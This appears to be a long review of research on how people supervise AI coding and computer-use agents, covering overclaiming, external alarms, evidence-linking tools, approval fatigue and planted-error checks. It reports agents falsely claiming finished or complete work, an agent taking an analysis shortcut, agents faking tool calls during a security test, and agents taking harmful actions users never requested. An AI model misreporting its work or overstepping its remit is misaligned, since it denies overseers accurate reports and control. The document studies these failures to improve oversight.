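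Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent them to the wrong repository. Another reported that a website's new version was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy reading came from the old version. The test results and the healthy reading were real, but a supervisor who saw them still wouldn't have known where the changes had gone or whether the new version was healthy.

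*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and 23% of these involved inaccurate self-reporting. That is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how many reports were inaccurate, and it leaves out false reports that developers believed.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent overall, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose. The rise was not significant within either code editors or command-line tools. It may partly reflect a shift towards command-line tools, where inaccurate reports made up 27% of complaints, compared with 20% in editors.

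### Claims of success after failure

A supervisor most needs an accurate report when the work has failed. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The agent's average score was higher than people had achieved on the same benchmark. It fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the 71 failures, it finished by claiming success. In the other seven, it ran out of steps six times and a content filter stopped it once, so it never reported a failure itself.

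The agent also claimed success in 267 of the 290 tasks it solved. A supervisor who knew only its overall record would expect it to succeed 80.3% of the time. A claim of success should raise her estimate only to 80.7% (267 of 331), so it adds almost no information.

An agent's admission of failure may deserve more trust than its claim to have finished. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents that had to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial completion. These numbers are small, but they suggest that supervisors should spend their checking time on claims that the work is finished.

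Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, looked at claims about how much work an agent had done. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service, and to state what they had covered. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent still missed at least one file. The 774 incomplete reviews divided as follows:

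| What the agent reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 409 | 53% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 20% |

Leaving something out is misleading here because the user had asked what the review covered and would probably take silence to mean it was complete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the test demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to everyday tasks.

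Training may be part of the cause. If the people or software grading a model see only its final message, they may reward a convincing claim that the work is finished as highly as finished work. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for an earlier model, o3, which made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by rewarding honest admissions of failure, but its later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

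### An alarm that does not wait for the report

Kumar and colleagues built an external alarm, also called CURA, that watches the run and looks for signs of trouble. At each step, it combines six signals into a score, $S_t$. The signals include how often the agent has recently written phrases like "not working", how much text it produces, and how far the screen differs from what a model trained on successful runs would predict. The alarm keeps a running total:

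$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

Normal steps bring the total back towards zero, while continuing trouble makes it grow. At the researchers' main setting, the alarm goes off when the total reaches about 17. One odd step scoring 1.5 would add only 1 to the total, but 17 such steps in a row would set off the alarm.

The researchers chose this threshold using only successful runs, so that at most 10% of them would set off the alarm. Their method gives 95% confidence that this limit holds for similar tasks. It doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

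Discrimination, measured by d', makes it possible to compare the alarm with the agent's own report. The first row below treats the lack of a success claim as a warning. (The d' values are calculated here from the published rates.)

| Warning sign | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not claim success | 10% | 8% | 0.12 |
| External alarm goes off | 42% | 7% | 1.31 |

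When the alarm caught a failure, it typically went off 31 steps before the run ended, while someone could still intervene. An alarm that measured only how much text the agent produced caught 34% of failures with a similar rate of false alarms. Much of the warning therefore comes from run length, since failing runs tend to last longer.

The researchers also reran 70 of the failed tasks with the alarm set to bring in a stronger model. This happened 38 times, and the agent completed 23 of the tasks. It also completed 23 when the stronger model was the planner for all 70.

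The alarm still missed more than half of the failures. It caught 61% of those involving several applications but only 22% in a web browser and none in the media player or document editor, where failures tended to be quick and uneventful. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan that assumed the wrong formatting style. The hospital agent that swapped days and months would probably also appear to be working normally.

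All these results come from one agent on one set of tasks. When the researchers kept the same threshold but gave the agent a stronger planner, the false-alarm rate tripled, so users would have to recalibrate the alarm after changing the agent.

### What stated reasoning adds

An agent's reasoning can contain signs of trouble that its report leaves out. Kumar and colleagues describe a run in which the agent wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and then declared the task done. Phrases suggesting a change of approach appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, so they had more room for such phrases.

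Stated reasoning may still leave out what led to an answer. Smyth and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2025, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that found such omissions. Suppose the gym owner's agent copies a formula from an old comment in the code, then writes a paragraph deriving it from the billing rules. The derivation might be sound, but the owner wouldn't learn that the formula came from a comment that could be out of date.

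Supervisors may also see very little of the agent's reasoning. Only 11% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had any separately recorded reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters. They took this to mean that the software had recorded summaries.

Trying to fix this problem through training could make it harder to detect. Kumar and colleagues cite 2025 research in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning could teach it to hide what the monitor was looking for. They recommend never training an agent against its own monitor. For now, doubt expressed in an agent's reasoning is a good reason to check its work, but confidence isn't enough to justify skipping the check.

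### Linking claims to evidence

Supervisors need evidence not written by the agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose three sources: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They also discuss drawbacks, such as people losing privacy when someone else holds a record of what their agents do.

Software can often work out an agent's progress from recorded events without asking the agent. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a system that relied on agents to mark each stage of a task. The system stopped 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing and 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. The markers could help diagnose a problem, but relying on them alone to track progress was unsafe.

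*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. In one example, an agent wrote a report on how air pollution varies through the day. A reviewer could start from a finding, open the plot that supported it, and follow the links to the script that drew the plot. She could also see that the first version of the script had failed and how the agent had repaired it.

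LEDGER copies the underlying records directly, but a language model decides how to group and link them, so some links may be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records available beside the graph. They demonstrated the tool on two sessions and did not test whether it helps people find errors.

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to cite its evidence as it writes. For each sentence, the model names the tool result that supports it and states whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that result. A separate check confirms that the result exists, contains the cited evidence and supports the sentence. During training, an answer gets no reward if any citation fails this check.

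The trained model answered 78% of test questions correctly, compared with 71% for the same model trained to use tools without citations. Its citations scored 94% for traceability, so some answers with valid evidence were still wrong. Yu and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, evaluated the system itself and not its effect on a supervisor's judgment.

A second AI system can also look for unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, instructions based on the kinds of unfaithful claim they had found. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. They also defined the categories and judged the claims themselves, so the detector may do less well when other people decide what counts as unfaithful.

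Different claims need different evidence, and even good evidence leaves some questions open:

| Claim | Evidence to show beside it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed all 40 files." | A log of the lines the agent saw in each file | The agent missed a problem in a file it read |
| "All tests pass." | The test results and the version of the code tested | No test includes a refund |
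| "The new version is live." | The version number from the running website | The new version has a fault |
| "Reminders reduced missed appointments." | The data, the script and the table of results | The managers wanted fewer empty slots |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome the agent claims without a matching check in the log. In the gym example, "All tests pass" would appear with a note that no test had run. The note would be a useful warning even if the owner couldn't read the code.

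An action log can mislead too. *AgentSWE* points out that a completed entry doesn't show that the files ended up in the right state.

The agent must not be able to alter the record either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Smyth and colleagues report that METR later found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Some of the agents had expected the scorer to read those transcripts.

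Only a few studies have tested tools of this kind with users. *HANSEL* gives people working copies of the web pages behind an agent's answer, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In a small user study, it reduced the time people took and the effort they reported, but neither measures how many errors they caught.

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) lets users check the state of a web page at important steps instead of replaying everything the agent did. If the agent is booking a hotel for two adults, for instance, the page should show two adults before the agent continues. Nine people completed more tasks with this system than with two alternatives, and gave the agent less guidance. But the system also helps the agent notice and correct its own mistakes, so people may have succeeded more often because they had fewer errors to catch.

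## How closely do people watch agents in practice?

A link from an agent's claim to its evidence helps only if the supervisor follows it. Usage records show how often people approve, refuse or interrupt an agent's work. Researchers have also asked users how they supervise agents and watched a few people do it.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how people supervised Claude Code up to early 2026. By default, the agent asked them to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. They could also interrupt it during a turn, the period from when it starts working until it stops.

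People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

Anthropic thinks this reflects a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, supervisors don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters.

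The same figures could mean that people check less. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and more of those turns ran without anyone approving the actions. The Decoder reported that these users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

Some of the extra interruptions may also have replaced refusals. A user can stop a mistake by refusing permission or by interrupting, so someone who turns off the permission prompts can only interrupt. In the invented figures below, two experienced users both interrupt 9% of turns, but one catches more mistakes than a new user and the other catches fewer. Each user has 100 turns, 20 of which contain a mistake.

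| | New user | Experienced, better-aimed checking | Experienced, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes stopped at a prompt | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistakes stopped by interrupting | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Sound turns interrupted | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Interruption rate | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Mistakes stopped in total | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These shares combine new and experienced users. A growing share of corrections as users gained experience would support Anthropic's reading, while a growing share of interruptions for slowness would count against it.

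Experienced users may differ from new users in other ways too. Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised differently from other people from the start.

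To separate the two readings, researchers would need to follow the same people on comparable tasks and have someone else judge which turns contained mistakes. They could then count how many mistakes people stopped, by either method, and how often people stopped sound work.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff also don't show whether people became less careful. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A better agent needs less correction, so the improvement could explain the fall. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have missed the same errors that the staff missed.

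For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits. One likely reason for the lower share on complex tasks is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### What a 97% approval rate means

People who face many permission prompts may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026 and describes this as a sign that many users click through without reviewing each command.

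They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. Let $s$ be the share of requests that deserve refusal, and let $H$ and $F$ be the user's hit rate and false-alarm rate (here, the shares of bad and harmless requests refused). The approval rate is

$$A = 1 - [\,sH + (1-s)F\,]$$

Four very different users could each approve 97% of requests:

| | Requests that deserve refusal | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
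|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Refuses at random without reading | 3% | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Misses most of the danger | 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 0.5% | 100% | 2.5% | 97% |

Telling them apart requires knowing which requests the user should have refused. If there was only one such request in a thousand, a user who read every word and judged perfectly would still approve 99.9% of requests.

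The prompts people see are also an unrepresentative sample of what agents do. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. If people silence the prompts for routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier on average, which would make a 97% approval rate more worrying. But the least careful users may have silenced all prompts, in which case their behaviour would barely affect the approval rate.

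Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than prompts, as Anthropic suggests, but the rejection rate also depends on how much there is to object to. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, whereas a prompt may only be for permission to run the tests.

### Comparing people with an automatic check

Anthropic published the 97% figure to explain why new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic also advertised that business customers using auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, so it had a commercial interest in finding that it was safe to prompt users less often.

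It did run a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

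The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so they may have become more willing to approve everything without getting worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, their d', which measures that ability, fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If their refusals of harmless commands also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, d' stayed at about 0.9 and only their willingness to approve changed.

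The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, because they were using a test environment and had no code or customers of their own to protect. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful than usual, though they didn't know what the study was measuring. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that a prompt can fail to make people read, but the rate on real projects could be quite different.

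Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how common such harm is in either mode.

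The earlier post on auto mode described a harder test of the classifier, using 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared project's history. The post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

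### What developers say they do

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four forms of oversight work:

- **A priori control:** setting limits before the task starts, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
- **Co-planning:** agreeing on an approach with the agent and breaking the task into smaller pieces.
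- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary.
- **Post hoc review:** checking and correcting the result afterwards.

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that people didn't watch because they had divided the work into small tasks. On important software, the agent often finished in a minute or less, so a developer could wait and read the result.

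Even then, developers took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. One used two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. People also tended to trust the agent when they knew least about the subject. One said of a software library they had never used, "I usually will have to trust the model." Others were much stricter. A developer whose colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked said, "I read every single line."

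Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the four forms of work are better evidence of what developers can do than of what most do. By contrast, ten of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched their agents, but small groups of volunteers can easily differ this much.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions and oversight:

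| How they oversee agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when needed | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

People could choose several answers, so the 40% who let agents run and the 31% who review each step can overlap. At least 9% of respondents must both interrupt agents and let them run with little monitoring, presumably on different tasks. One interviewee left an agent alone to write tests inside a single folder, where a mistake would do little harm. Another hoped the agent would do the right thing. About a quarter of respondents watched which files the agent read, the detail that Claude Code users had objected to losing.

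Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third (33.6%) said they skimmed them, and a fifth (20.6%) said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first, but said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring."

Much of this inattention is selective. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention if dangerous requests are easy to recognize, but it would not help with an ordinary request to run a script that quietly overwrites the wrong file.

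People may also overestimate how careful they are. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands. This gap suggests that the survey answers need checking against behaviour, though it doesn't show that the respondents were wrong about themselves, because they were different people from the testers and were working on real projects.

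### Watching supervisors at work

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers as a coding agent wrote a script to copy data between spreadsheets. All four paid close attention at the start. They puzzled over the request, and most read the plan and the preceding conversation. Once the agent began writing and running code, two of them looked away from the screen until the agent needed them or finished. Another said "I'm not reading all of that" when faced with a long block of output.

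The four people judged the agent's work mainly by the spreadsheet it produced. One noticed inconsistencies and gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was right. Once the spreadsheet looked correct, nobody changed the code. Afterwards, none of the four could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what its first function did.

An engineer who forgets how many functions a script has could still catch an error, since checking a result doesn't require memorising the code. But only two of the four participants felt confident that the script could handle unusual cases, and nobody tried to make it handle them. With four people and one short task, the study is only suggestive evidence that attention falls after planning, though it fits the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data.

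Some supervisors study an agent's work closely without watching it live. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork with a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under set conditions, then examines their outputs, traces and logs.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly, then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used data from a single fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed.

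Suppose three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second. An agent that measures only the second fly will report the correct average of 10, but it will wrongly report 4 if it measures only the first fly next time. The laboratory found the shortcut only because it checked how the agent had reached its answer.

The team also looked for quick ways to check whether an analysis still made sense. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show one line rising as the other falls. A researcher could see at a glance if it didn't. But the plot could look plausible even if the agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen when one programming language numbers the frames from zero and another from one.

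These researchers were being paid to find out how agents fail, so they probably checked more thoroughly than most users would. (Passi also worked on the interviews with 17 developers, so the two accounts may share some assumptions about what counts as good oversight.)

### What each kind of evidence misses

A usage log records what people click, but not what they looked at, understood, or checked in another program. If the hospital analyst leaves her agent alone for an afternoon, the log will show no interruptions, whether she went to the cinema or spent those hours comparing the agent's totals with the clinics' own figures.

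She could tell an interviewer what she did and why, but she couldn't describe the errors she never noticed. Seventeen interviews also can't show how common her habits are. A large survey of a representative sample could estimate that, but Salerno and colleagues surveyed volunteers, who may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users. Even a representative survey would measure how many people say they check, not how well they do it.

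### Too many agents to watch

Close supervision becomes harder as agents do more between messages. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 coding-agent sessions containing 20,577 tool executions and 2,336 human-to-agent episodes, or about nine executions per episode. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If an agent asked for permission once a minute, the average user would have to make 1,200 decisions a week.

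Reading the full record afterwards also takes a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. Giving each one a minute of attention an hour would keep 500 people constantly busy. A company could instead check a random sample of 1%, but if 30 of the 30,000 agents were doing something seriously wrong, the sample would have only about a one in four chance of including any of them ($1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$).

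Automatic alarms can direct people's attention better than random sampling, but most of their warnings will be false when problems are this rare. At the rates Kumar and colleagues measured, their external alarm would flag about 13 of the 30 bad agents and 2,100 of the others. Someone who reviewed every flagged run without making a mistake would approve more than 99% of them.

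## What has made people better at catching errors?

It is hard to watch even three agents closely, and nobody can do it for thousands, so researchers have looked for ways to help people find more errors in the time they have for checking. These methods all take time, and some also annoy people or make them reject good work.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid jumping to a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the approach with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

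Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forms of cognitive forcing: they had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
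| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Forcing also didn't improve people's overall results. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so people with forcing rejected slightly more good suggestions.

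If each departure from the AI's choice counts as a rejection, people's ability to tell the AI's correct choices from its wrong ones (d') rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and they also became more willing to reject its choices. These rough estimates suggest that forcing improved people's judgment as well as making them more suspicious.

The evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing is mixed, despite its reputation for being unpopular. People rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in it and their wish to use it didn't differ significantly. The claim that forcing is unpopular rests mainly on a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This may be partly because people who noticed the AI's mistakes trusted it less.

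Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others on a stricter measure, which required both finding the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so it isn't clear whether people need to commit to an answer or only to slow down.

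Forcing has been less successful with text from a language model. In the customer-support study by Ashktorab and colleagues, some people wrote their own answer first, some read the reference document first, and others saw the document's most relevant passages highlighted. These measures didn't significantly reduce the harm from made-up information, and the overall improvement in the answers wasn't significant either (p = 0.08).

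People may have had little room to improve. They used the model's text in 92% of tasks where it was right and only 13% of those where it was made up, probably because they had the document in front of them. The study was also small and used an old model, Flan-T5-XXL.

Having to write first on some tasks may have made people rely more on the model's text in other tasks. When they didn't have to write first, people in the group that sometimes did used the model's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the researchers suspect that people were making up for the extra effort. One participant said it was easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch.

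The hospital analyst can't do four hours of work herself before she looks at the agent's version, but she can write down a prediction before opening the merged file, such as that no routine appointment should involve a wait of more than six months. She might then find an eleven-month wait harder to dismiss, because it would contradict her own prediction. This extrapolates from the meal experiment, and choosing an ingredient is much simpler than judging a merge.

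### Warnings that appear only when reliance seems misplaced

Forcing people to think through an AI's answer slows them down even when the AI is right. A constantly displayed reliability indicator avoids this delay, but *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that monitoring such information continually can increase workload. An alternative is to warn people only when they seem to be relying on the AI too much.

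*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested warnings on people working with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could let the drone inspect the road or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, and an indicator always showed its current reliability. Some people got a warning if they kept choosing the drone during the storm. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea."

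| During the storm | No warning | Written warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures people inspected themselves | 22% | 63% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Correct inspections | 60% | 72% |

The indicator alone had little effect. All four warnings led people to inspect more pictures themselves, and the written warning had the largest effect. Correct inspections did not differ significantly across the groups, which had only 18 to 29 people each.

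The d' values measure how well the person and the drone performed together. In the storm, the drone was close to guessing, while people judged about 86% of their pictures correctly. The warning therefore helped by getting people to take over, and there is no sign that it made them better at seeing potholes.

Okamura and Yamada could time the warnings well because they controlled the weather in their experiment. An agent's software can rarely detect when the agent is unreliable, but it may have a record of the agent's accuracy on each kind of work. If an agent gets 95% of its calculations right but only 65% of its merges, a warning could appear when the analyst accepts a merge without opening it. She would then check the kind of work the agent more often gets wrong, but the warning wouldn't show which merges were wrong.

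The software that Fukuchi and Yamada built to leave out unnecessary cues predicts what the person will do. Let $p$ be the AI's chance of success. Let $r_0$ be the predicted chance that the person delegates the task without seeing a cue, and $r_1$ the chance if they see one. The expected benefit of the cue is

$$B = |r_0 - p| - |r_1 - p|$$

In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The software predicted a 35% chance that the person would delegate without a cue and a 66% chance with one. The cue would cut the gap between the AI's chance of success and the person's chance of delegating from about 50 percentage points to 20, so the software showed it, and the person delegated successfully.

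The software's predictions matched people's choices about 82% of the time. In one case where they didn't, a person had seen the AI get three tasks in a row wrong, but the software still predicted a 96% chance that he would delegate. So it left out the cue, and he did a task himself that the AI would have got right.

The formula also leaves out the person's own ability. Someone with a 50% chance of success should always delegate to an AI with a 70% chance, rather than delegating 70% of the time.

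### Questions before approval

A comprehension gate requires the supervisor to show that she understands an action before the agent can take it. For instance, if an agent requests permission to run a command called "clean up old records", the supervisor might have to say which table will lose rows and roughly how many. It is harder to answer such a question without reading the request than to click "approve" without reading it.

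*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a pilot study of such gates in high school computer science classes. The study compares an ordinary confirmation prompt, a gate where students predict what the action will do, and verification questions written by the agent. Some requests contain planted misbehaviour, such as a changed setting or a misleading summary. The study counts how often students catch these and how often they flag harmless requests, so it could show whether students judge requests better or are only more suspicious of them. The published abstract gives no results.

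Sabri also tests whether a compromised agent can mislead people by writing the questions. If the command deletes both test accounts and paying customers' accounts, the agent could ask only about the test accounts. A supervisor who answered correctly might then feel surer about approving the deletion. The surrounding software could avoid this by basing its questions on the command rather than on the agent's description.

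Gates would take a lot of the supervisor's time if they applied to every request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each question takes 20 seconds to answer. She would spend about five and a half hours on questions for each dangerous request. If the gate applied only to deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and these made up 50 of the 1,000, she would spend about 17 minutes. But a dangerous request that looked routine would then go through without a question.

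### Planted errors

Airports have long tested security screeners while they work. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. A system called threat image projection adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some real bags. The screener then sees a message saying whether she caught it. The airport learns how many threats she catches, and she gets regular practice.

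Practice matters partly because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

A follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), found that people had become less willing to report a target, though their ability to tell targets from non-targets hadn't fallen. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short periods of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting them when targets became rare again.

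Planted errors may therefore work mainly by making people more willing to reject outputs, including good ones. Suppose a supervisor with a d' of 2 reviews 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. If she catches 70% of the errors, she will also reject about 70 good outputs. If practice raises her hit rate to 84% without changing her d', she will catch one or two more errors but reject about 155 good outputs. This may be reasonable if each rejected output only gets a quick second look.

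The method would need some changes for agent work because an error planted in a hospital's records could end up in a report, whereas a fictional gun in an X-ray image can't hurt anyone. The software would have to plant the error in a copy of the records, reveal it once the supervisor had decided, and make sure later steps used the correct version.

Planted errors should also resemble the ones the agent makes. Practice at spotting misspelled clinic names probably won't help the analyst notice swapped dates. Reusing errors that people found in earlier runs would be better, although this leaves out the kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

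Screeners judge many bags an hour, while the analyst may judge only one merge a day. She would get more practice if she reviewed smaller pieces, such as 200 patient matches a week. If 1% of the matches are wrong, she would see about two real errors a week. Adding eight planted errors would raise the share of wrong matches to nearly 5%. If she caught 60 of the 80 errors planted over ten weeks, her estimated hit rate would be 75%, give or take about 10 percentage points. She would also have to count the good matches she rejected.

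Feedback may help with agent work too, as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. Supervisors might then focus on finding the planted errors instead of the real ones.

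### Random spot checks

Planted errors show how well the supervisor is checking, while random spot checks estimate how often the agent is wrong. If a share $p$ of its outputs are wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of items are wrong, 20 random checks have about a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 checks.

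A set of checks with no errors also limits how high the error rate is likely to be. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ clean checks in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

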